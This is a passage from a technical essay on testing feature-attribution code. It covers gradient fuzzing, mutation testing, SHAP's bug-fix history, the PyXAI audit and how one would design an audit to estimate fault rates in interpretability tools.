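Random inputs rarely produce special cases, so the tester has to add them. Useful ones include a feature equal to its baseline value, a baseline of zero, two features whose effects cancel, and a batch of one input. For example, a DeepLIFT program divides by the change in an activation, so it needs a separate rule for when that change is zero, and random decimal inputs may never trigger that rule.

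Even thousands of passing cases don't prove that the code is correct. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes this limitation of metamorphic testing.

### Stored outputs

A regression test saves the results of one version of a program and compares later versions with them. This is an easy way to notice that an update has changed the results. For example, a stored result for a suitable batch could have revealed the max-pooling bug when users upgraded Captum.

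But the stored result may already be wrong. If the developer saves (−8, 4, 0) while the subtraction is reversed, the faulty code will pass the test from then on, and the test will fail when someone repairs the code. A developer in a hurry might then undo the repair. Storing a result from an independent calculation, such as the (8, −4, 0) we worked out by hand, is much safer. If no such result exists, a comment that the stored numbers are unverified would at least warn the next developer.

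### Testing the framework's gradients

Attribution code can follow its specification exactly and still return wrong numbers if the framework calculates a gradient incorrectly. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, looked for such mistakes in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow by fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically generated inputs. Their tool, NablaFuzz, tests one framework function at a time.

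It first runs the function ten times on the same input, and skips functions that give random results. It then calculates the gradient in three ways:

- Reverse mode works back from the output to the inputs. Attribution code normally uses this mode because one pass gives the gradient for every feature.
- Forward mode works from the inputs to the output, and needs a separate pass for each input.
- Finite differences use only the function's outputs, as in the gradient checks described earlier.

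If all three agree, NablaFuzz treats the gradient as a new function and repeats the test on it, which checks second derivatives.

A bug in PyTorch's `trace` function, which adds up the diagonal of a table of numbers, shows why it is useful to compare forward-mode and reverse-mode gradients. For a table with four rows and two columns, which has two diagonal entries, forward mode correctly gave two entries a gradient of 1, but reverse mode gave three entries a gradient of 1. An attribution method using reverse mode could therefore have attributed the output partly to a number that doesn't affect it.

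The two modes can also both be wrong in the same way. PyTorch's `hardshrink` function sets values near zero to zero, and a setting determines how near. With the setting at 0, the function returns its input unchanged, so its gradient should be 1 everywhere. At an input of 0, both modes gave a gradient of 0, and only finite differences gave the correct value of 1.

NablaFuzz detected 173 bugs. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 144 of them and rejected 6. The confirmed bugs fall into the following groups.

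| Location of the bug | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|
| Reverse mode only | 46 |
| Forward mode only | 14 |
| Both modes | 47 |
| The function itself, without gradients | 33 |
| The framework's own gradient-checking functions | 4 |

The last row means that a gradient check can fail because the checker itself is wrong. Some disagreements also have harmless causes, such as a corner in the function or low numerical precision. Filtering out these cases reduced the share of gradient disagreements that were false alarms from 66.7% to 22.4%.

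These counts don't measure how often users get wrong attributions. The researchers tested versions from 2022, and several of their published examples involve unusual inputs or settings. But PyTorch's developers marked six of the bugs as high priority, including one in which an activation function returned gradients of 0 instead of 1.

Several later tools test compilers, which rewrite a model to make it run faster. The tool in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) generates models and compares their behaviour with and without compilation. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models return wrong outputs without an error or warning. On their benchmark, five existing testing techniques together detected only 33.8% of such bugs. Their tool, which adapts existing tests to resemble past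 bugs, found 23 new ones, all of which the developers confirmed or fixed.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) similarly looks for the pattern of a known bug in related functions. Anyone who compiles a model can borrow the idea to test attributions, though these tools weren't designed for that. Compilation is supposed to leave the function a model computes unchanged, so Integrated Gradients should give the same attributions before and after, apart from rounding.

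### Inserting faults on purpose

Tests that pass on correct code may also pass on faulty code. Mutation testing checks for this. The tester makes one small change to a working program, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and runs all the tests. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that fault. The tester then restores the program and tries another change.

Mutation testing has mostly served a different purpose in machine learning. *DeepMutation* (2018) inserts faults into training data, training programs and trained networks to judge the quality of test data. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, object that such work doesn't clearly separate the program from its tests, and question whether the inserted faults are realistic. The first objection doesn't apply to attribution code, which is an ordinary program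 with separate tests, but the second might. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes a later tool, DeepCrime, that bases its changes on faults found in practice, and a tester of attribution code can do the same.

The six faults below are mistakes a programmer could plausibly make. Most of the tests are familiar, but the single-feature change is new. The tester starts at the baseline and moves only one feature to its input value. The method must then attribute the whole change in output to that feature and zero to every other feature. This holds for Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Baseline Shapley on a model of any size.

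In the worked function, changing only x1 from 1 to 3 raises the output by 6, and changing only x2 from 0 to 2 lowers it by 6. To see what happens when the code explains the wrong class, suppose the model has outputs −f and f, and the code explains −f instead of f.

| Fault | Only x1 changes | Only x2 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0, 0) | (0, −6, 0) |
| Sign reversed | (−6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) |
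| Multiplier missing | (3, −2, 0) | (4, −3, 0) |
| 50 steps summed | (300, 0, 0) | (0, −300, 0) |
| First two features swapped | (0, 6, 0) | (−6, 0, 0) |
| Absolute values taken | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Wrong class explained | (−6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) |

Every fault gives a wrong result in at least one column. Mistakenly taking absolute values changes the result only when the chosen feature lowers the output, so the tester should try both features that raise the output and features that lower it. Changing one pixel of an image may barely affect the output, so the tester can change a patch instead and check that the attributions inside it sum to the change in output and that all the others are zero. If the patch is in the top-right corner, this also catches a swap of height and width.

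### Which test catches which fault?

The next table compares this test with five others, assuming the tester chooses a sensible input and a non-zero baseline and computes the required outputs in separate code.

| Fault | Normalised picture | Weight randomisation | Completeness | Single-feature change | Negated output | Linear model with known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
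| Multiplier missing | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steps summed | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Features swapped | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Absolute values taken | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong class explained | No | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A viewer can spot swapped features in a normalised picture if the swap turns a bird on its side. In a bar chart of income, age and debt, a viewer who doesn't know the right answer would see nothing odd. Nor can a viewer tell from the picture that the code has taken absolute values, because the display usually takes them anyway.

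Weight randomisation gives an ambiguous result for absolute values. In the earlier example with new weights, the rank correlation is −0.5 for the correct attributions and 0.5 for their absolute values. The 0.5 might lead someone to investigate if they expected signed attributions from Integrated Gradients to change completely. But correct code could also produce a correlation of 0.5 on another model, so the test doesn't reliably find the fault.

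A completeness test can detect code that wrongly takes the absolute value of each attribution, as long as at least one correct attribution is negative. For the worked function, the faulty values sum to 12 instead of 4. If every feature raised the output, taking absolute values would change nothing, so the test would miss the bug.

The negated-output test doesn't detect the missing multiplier, even though that fault isn't a constant factor. The average gradient changes sign with the output, so (4, −2, 0) becomes (−4, 2, 0), as the relation requires. Code that swaps features passes for a similar reason. Whether the test catches code that explains the wrong class depends on which outputs the tester negates. If the tester negates every output, that includes the output of the wrong class, so the code passes. If the tester negates only the intended class's output, the code's result doesn't change,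 and the test fails as it should.

A test on a linear model with only one output can't detect code that explains the wrong class. Adding a second output to the earlier model, 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3·x3 + 7, fixes this. If the second output is −x1 + 4·x2 + x3, the correct attributions are (6, −10, 12) for the first output and (−3, 8, 4) for the second, so code that explains the wrong output is easy to spot.

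Mutation testing shows how much these details matter. A test that uses only x1 + x2 + x3 and moves from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) catches two of the six faults: the reversed sign and the summed steps. The better linear model catches five, and adding a second output catches all six. None of these versions takes noticeably longer to run.

### A small set of tests

Either the single-feature change or the linear model with two outputs covers every row of the table. Both are worth using because they test different things. The linear model gives exact expected values and makes a fault easy to trace, but it lacks the complicated operations of a real network. The single-feature change works on the real network, including its preprocessing and hooks.

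Neither test checks how the code divides a joint effect between features. Code that takes the gradient only at the input is correct on any linear model and also passes both single-feature tests on the worked function. A third test, which changes both features in the worked function, catches this mistake because the code returns (10, −2, 0). A completeness check would also catch it.

The known answer for the worked function also exposes a Shapley program that tries only one order of adding features, which completeness misses.

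The same three tests would also catch a DeepLIFT program that treats multiplication as linear, because it also returns (10, −2, 0). A tester can confirm this by deleting the program's rule for products and running the tests again. Deleting the rule for max pooling would reveal more about what the tests miss, because none of the three small examples uses max pooling. The single-feature change on the real network might catch the missing rule, but only if the network has a max-pooling layer and the changed feature affects it.

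## How common are these faults in interpretability tools?

No published study appears to give a rate of implementation faults in attribution code. The faults in Captum, SHAP and the Keras example show that mistakes reach public software, but people found them one at a time, and we don't know how many correct programs exist for each faulty one. The available evidence is indirect and consists of SHAP's record of repairs, an outside audit of a related tool, two studies of users' questions, and counts of similar faults in deep learning frameworks.

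### SHAP's record of repairs

SHAP's release notes list roughly 100 fixes in the 17 releases from July 2023 to May 2026. Most concern installation, crashes, plots or compatibility with other software, and a few repair the completeness check. Judging by their descriptions, only three clearly address cases where SHAP returned wrong or missing numbers, either for the attributions or for the average output that the attributions start from.

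| Release | What the fix concerned | What users got before it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Tree models with missing data, under new versions of scikit-learn | Incorrect attributions |
| March 2026 | The path-dependent form with small background datasets | "Not a number" instead of a value |
| May 2026 | XGBoost models explained on graphics cards | Missing values sent down the wrong branch, and wrong totals for models with several classes |

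The May 2026 fault is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose a tree splits on whether income is above 50, returning 10 for yes and 2 for no. Half the background rows fall on each side, so the average output is 6. If the model sends a missing income down the "no" branch, it returns 2, and the correct attribution to income is −4. An explainer that sends the missing value down the "yes" branch returns 4, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. A completeness check against the model's output would catch this, but only on a row with a missing value.

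The wrong totals in the same entry are a less serious problem. XGBoost adds a starting value to each class's score, and SHAP's GPU code didn't preserve these values when they differed between classes. Losing them shifts the average output but doesn't change any feature's attribution, because a constant cancels out of every difference in the Shapley formula.

The March 2025 fault arose with new versions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Captum's max-pooling bug also appeared after a change in another library, when PyTorch changed the form of the gradient it passed on. Attribution code can therefore become faulty without anyone editing it, so a fault rate would have to refer to particular combinations of tool and library versions.

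Three out of roughly 100 is probably too low, because about 20 other entries could describe either a crash or wrong numbers. For example, an October 2023 entry describes a fix to explanations for NGBoost, a library of tree-based models, when each tree uses only some of the features. The old code might have crashed or credited the wrong features. A January 2024 entry describes a fix to the calculation of interaction values (credit for pairs of features) for another kind of tree model. A May 2026 entry describes a correction to the limit on model runs in an explainer that samples feature orders. The old limit may only have affected the approximation error. Someone would have to read the code changes to settle these cases.

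The rule also leaves out faults in the display, which can show the user a wrong plot even when the attributions are correct. In March 2024 the developers corrected the threshold that decides which negative contributions appear in one kind of plot. In May 2026 they fixed another plot whose code reversed an array and then discarded the result.

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution libraries, released code that silently returned wrong values at least twice in under three years. That count leaves out the "not a number" fault, which was visible to users. That record isn't enough to estimate the chance that a particular SHAP value is wrong, because most users don't explain XGBoost models on graphics cards, many datasets have no missing values, and the notes cover only the faults that somebody found.

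### The audit of PyXAI

In November 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues published an audit of PyXAI, a tool that uses logic to explain tree-based models. *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* reports incorrect explanations on most of the datasets they tested.

PyXAI gives explanations such as abductive and contrastive ones instead of a number for each feature. An abductive explanation is a set of conditions that guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a set of changes that would alter the prediction. A program can audit an abductive explanation by searching for an input that meets all the conditions but gets a different prediction, which would prove the explanation wrong.

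In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, PyXAI's maintainers accept one of the reported faults. PyXAI did not properly implement the rule for tied votes among the trees of a two-class random forest, which led to incorrect explanations in some cases. The maintainers have fixed this. Citing the audit's figures, they describe such cases as not very frequent, and they expect them to be rarer in forests with more trees.

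That expectation is plausible for a single input. If trees voted at random, ten would tie about 25% of the time and 100 about 8%, while an odd number of trees can't tie. But an abductive explanation guarantees the same prediction for every input that meets its conditions. If PyXAI counts a tie as positive and the forest counts it as negative, one tied input among them is enough to break the guarantee, even when the vote on the input being explained wasn't close. The maintainers give no figures for larger forests to support their expectation.

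They attribute most of the other discrepancies to different definitions. In their example, a model allows a patient to have a medication if the patient is over 5 and either is no older than 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, PyXAI can return "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under the audit's definition, this is an error, because "aged 25" guarantees the prediction without "unvaccinated". PyXAI builds explanations from the model's own conditions, such as "over 5", and cannot replace the conditions on age with an exact value.

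The maintainers argue that their version is more informative because it covers patients of other ages. They make a similar point about contrastive explanations. Under the audit's definition, the explanation is "change the age", although changing it to 26 would make no difference. PyXAI's explanation is either an age of 5 or less, or an age over 30 together with the vaccine.

Huang and colleagues counted explanations that failed to guarantee the prediction separately from those that guaranteed it but included something unnecessary. "Over 5 and unvaccinated" guarantees the prediction, so whether it is faulty depends on the specification. An explanation that doesn't guarantee the prediction is wrong under either definition, and the tie-breaking bug produced such explanations.

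Some contrastive examples are harder to classify. PyXAI can use a "domain theory", which records how conditions are connected (for instance, anyone over 30 is also over 5). The maintainers report that two of the audit's erroneous examples disappear when PyXAI uses this theory, as they say it should. If users can easily leave the theory out, though, they can still get wrong explanations. Whether that is a software fault or a user's mistake depends on the documentation's instructions.

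Both groups also have a stake in the result because they develop logical explanation methods. But the maintainers' admission confirms the tie-breaking fault, and their worked example makes the disagreement over definitions easy to check.

The audit's percentages don't carry over to numerical attributions, which offer no guarantee for a search to refute, but the type of fault does. PyXAI and SHAP's tree code both work from their own representation of the model, and both departed from the model in an unusual case, PyXAI on a tied vote and SHAP on a missing value. An auditor of attribution tools should therefore deliberately include ties, missing values and similar cases. The dispute also shows that a count of "incorrect explanations" can easily mix coding faults with differences in specification.

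### What users ask about

Two 2025 studies examined what people ask about explanation tools on question-and-answer sites. Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, started with 695 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow that had one of nine tags, such as "SHAP" or "LIME". They removed duplicates and questions that described no difficulty, and two people sorted the remaining 663 into seven categories.

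| Difficulty | Share of 663 questions |
|---|---|
| Fitting the tool to a model or workflow | 31.1% |
| Plots | 30.0% |
| Compatibility with other software | 20.4% |
| Installation | 8.1% |
| Performance and resources | 6.8% |
| Disagreement between explanations | 2.1% |
| Converting or combining data | 1.5% |

None of the categories is for wrong attributions. Possible cases are scattered across the categories. For example, "performance" includes questions about SHAP values for invalid features and about LIME probabilities that didn't match the model's. Some of these might stem from coding faults, but a question alone rarely shows whether the library is faulty or the user made a mistake.

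The answers often don't help either. Based on the shares that Roy and colleagues give for each category, only about 29% of the questions had an answer that the asker had accepted. Nearly half of the questions about fitting a tool to a model had no answer at all.

Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 practitioners, and 36.5% chose disagreement between explanations as the difficulty that most affected their use of these tools. Only 2.1% of the questions were about this problem. Roy and colleagues suggest that people first ask about the technical problems that stop them from getting results, and notice inconsistent explanations later. Another possible reason is that an error message gives people something more specific to ask about than two conflicting lists of numbers do. Whatever the reason, the number of questions about a problem is a poor guide to how often people encounter it.

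Since correct explanations often disagree too, the survey can't tell us how many of these practitioners had met a bug.

Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the black box*, collected 999 questions from three Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow. They used software to group the questions into ten topics and read a sample of 278. Troubleshooting was the largest category at 38.1%, followed by interpreting features at 20.2% and visualisation at 14.3%. The sample gives a margin of error of about five percentage points for questions on these sites. The study didn't sample programs, so its figures can't be used to estimate the share of programs with faults.

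The smaller groups of questions reveal more about how people come to suspect a fault. Questions about configuring or using a model wrongly made up 6.5% of the total. Another 6.5% concerned feature importance that varied between models or conditions, including one from a user whose XGBoost importance scores didn't match SHAP's. Others asked how SHAP calculates its base value, the average output to which the attributions are added. Many apparent faults may come from users misunderstanding which quantity the tool computes.

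Which tools appear in the sample also depends on how the sites label questions. Sayyadnejad and colleagues looked for tags matching a list of 35 popular explanation packages and found them for only five: SHAP, LIME, ELI5, AIF360 and DALEX. Captum was on the list but had no tag of its own, so a question about it entered the study only if it carried another relevant tag, such as "saliency-map". The list contains no dedicated library for activation patching or attribution graphs. By their count, SHAP accounted for 67.2% of the appearances of explanation tools, which probably reflects how many people use SHAP more than how many faults it has.

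### Silent faults in deep learning frameworks

Researchers have counted silent faults more carefully in the frameworks that attribution code runs on than in the attribution code itself. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, studied Keras as part of TensorFlow. They defined a silent bug as one that causes wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message.

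The researchers started with 1,168 closed reports that TensorFlow's developers had labelled as Keras bugs. Three reviewers independently looked for silent bugs that the developers had acknowledged, somebody could reproduce, and a later version had fixed. They agreed on 57 at once, accepted another 26 after discussion, and later removed six that were duplicates, user mistakes or unresolved. That left 77, or 6.6% of the reports.

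| Effect of the bug | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 |
| Wrong message displayed | 15 |
| Model changed by saving or reloading | 10 |
| Wrong shape of output | 6 |
| Slower running or higher memory use | 4 |
| Wrong model structure | 3 |

One of the wrong calculations closely resembles the scaling faults in attribution code. Keras calculated the average loss by weighting every batch equally, even when the last batch was smaller. With a loss of 10 on a batch of two examples and 9 on a batch of one, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The error didn't affect training, because the gradients used the correct loss.

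A bug in saving models could have affected attributions more seriously. In the reported example, a small network's accuracy fell from 100% after training to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Anyone who reloaded such a network to explain its predictions would have got attributions for a damaged model, even if the attribution code was correct.

The 6.6% and SHAP's record measure different things. Tambon and colleagues also counted misleading messages and slow running, and their total of 1,168 included reports that turned out not to describe real bugs. The 23 wrong calculations alone are 2.0% of the reports. SHAP's three clear entries are a similar share of its fixes, about 3%, but the uncertain entries could raise that to over 20%. The study is more useful for showing that wrong calculations were the largest group of silent bugs in a heavily used framework with many developers. We have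 no reason to expect attribution libraries, which usually have fewer developers, to be free of such errors.

### Which faults go unreported

Both the Keras count and SHAP's notes depend on someone noticing a problem, and silent faults are the hardest to notice. Suppose users were ten times as likely to report a fault that stops the program as a silent one. If all the other Keras reports described real bugs, silent bugs would make up about 41% of the faults, not 6.6%. The factor of ten is invented to show how much the result depends on the difference in reporting rates, which nobody has measured.

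A tool's popularity also affects how many of its faults are reported. If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding and reporting a particular fault, a library with 10,000 users would get about ten reports of it on average, while a research script with three users would have a 0.3% chance of getting any. A long list of known bugs may therefore mean that a library has many users and careful maintainers, and a script may have no known bugs only because no one has looked for them.

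Research on faults can add to this bias through the way it selects them. *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) collected 770 faults from 105 AI software projects on GitHub, but considered only projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Based on the star counts that Sayyadnejad and colleagues recorded, that rule would exclude ten of the 35 popular explanation packages, including FastTreeSHAP, a faster version of SHAP's tree algorithm. It would also exclude most code written for a single paper.

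They also scored each bug report, adding a point for each criterion it met and subtracting one for each it missed. The criteria included a description of the failure, steps to reproduce it, details of the software and data required, and diagnostic evidence such as error messages. If these count as four criteria, a crash report that lacked only the software details would score 2 and stay in the collection. A report of a silent fault with the same gap would usually lack an error message too, so it would score 0 and be dropped. The rule is sensible for collecting reproducible faults, but it favours visible ones. Shah and colleagues warn that their shares describe the collection, not the prevalence of faults in AI software.

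Published corrections would give more direct evidence that a fault had affected a scientific result. They would severely undercount such cases, though, because a correction requires someone to find the fault, connect it to a particular paper, rerun the analysis and persuade the authors or the journal to act. SHAP's March 2025 fix, for example, gives a reason to recheck earlier papers that applied SHAP to tree models with missing data under a recent version of scikit-learn. But the release notes don't identify those papers, and readers can't tell whether a paper is one of them if it doesn't state its software versions.

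AI tools now write some attribution code too. SHAP's March 2026 release credits Copilot, a coding assistant, with several changes, including a fix for an error when formatting empty text. The May 2026 release credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and two human developers with rewriting the layer that connects SHAP's Python code to its faster compiled code. These credits don't indicate how often the AI tools' code is wrong.

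A rewrite of that layer can introduce a silent fault, whoever does it, because a mistake in passing arrays between the two parts could reorder or misread the numbers. In the same release, SHAP's developers added stored attribution values and more tests of the exact explainer, which should reveal many accidental changes. Private research code often has no such tests, and if AI tools make it quicker to write, the amount of unchecked attribution code may grow faster than the number of people available to check it.

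### What an audit would have to do

To estimate how common faults are, an auditor would first have to decide what to count. The share of libraries with a fault can be very different from the share of attributions that are wrong, because a library can have a fault in an option that hardly anyone uses. A practical unit is one method in one library, applied to one type of model with stated software versions. The auditor could also weight the results by how often people use each combination.

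The next step is to list the programs and draw a random sample, with popular libraries and research code in separate groups. Code released with papers would be fairly easy to include. Researchers would have to volunteer private code, perhaps under a promise of anonymity, and those who did might well be more careful than the rest.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 3% of programs are faulty, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no faulty programs. If it contains three, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A sample of 385 would narrow the interval to about 1.7 percentage points either way.

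Before running tests, the auditor should write down each program's specification from its documentation and ask the maintainers to confirm it. For PyXAI, this would have separated the tie-breaking fault from most of the argument about definitions. If the documentation doesn't specify which quantity the program computes, the auditor should record the omission as a separate result.

The tests could be the small ones from the previous section: a linear model with two outputs, a change to a single feature, and a model with a product. An auditor of SHAP can also use its brute-force explainer, which the developers added in 2019 for comparisons on small problems. For larger models, the auditor could compare the results of different libraries. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey of testing research, calls this differential testing.

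Mutation testing would then show how many faults these tests probably miss. If the tests detect 80% of the inserted faults and find real ones in 8 of 100 programs, a better estimate is 10 in 100. This correction assumes that real faults are about as easy to detect as inserted ones. That assumption would be more reasonable if the inserted faults were based on documented cases, such as an unregistered multiplication or a misrouted missing value.

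Shah and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how long an audit would take. They spent about 1,640 hours trying to reproduce 770 faults, or a little over two hours each, limiting each attempt to three hours. They reproduced 652. Of the 118 failures, 46 needed hardware, data or other resources that they couldn't obtain, and the other 72 didn't show the reported behaviour or were affected by changing versions or randomness. Auditors would face the same obstacles, particularly with old research code, and should report the programs they couldn't run instead of counting them as correct. At two hours per program, a sample of 385 would take about 770 hours. Writing the specifications would probably add a good deal to that, but a small team could still manage it.
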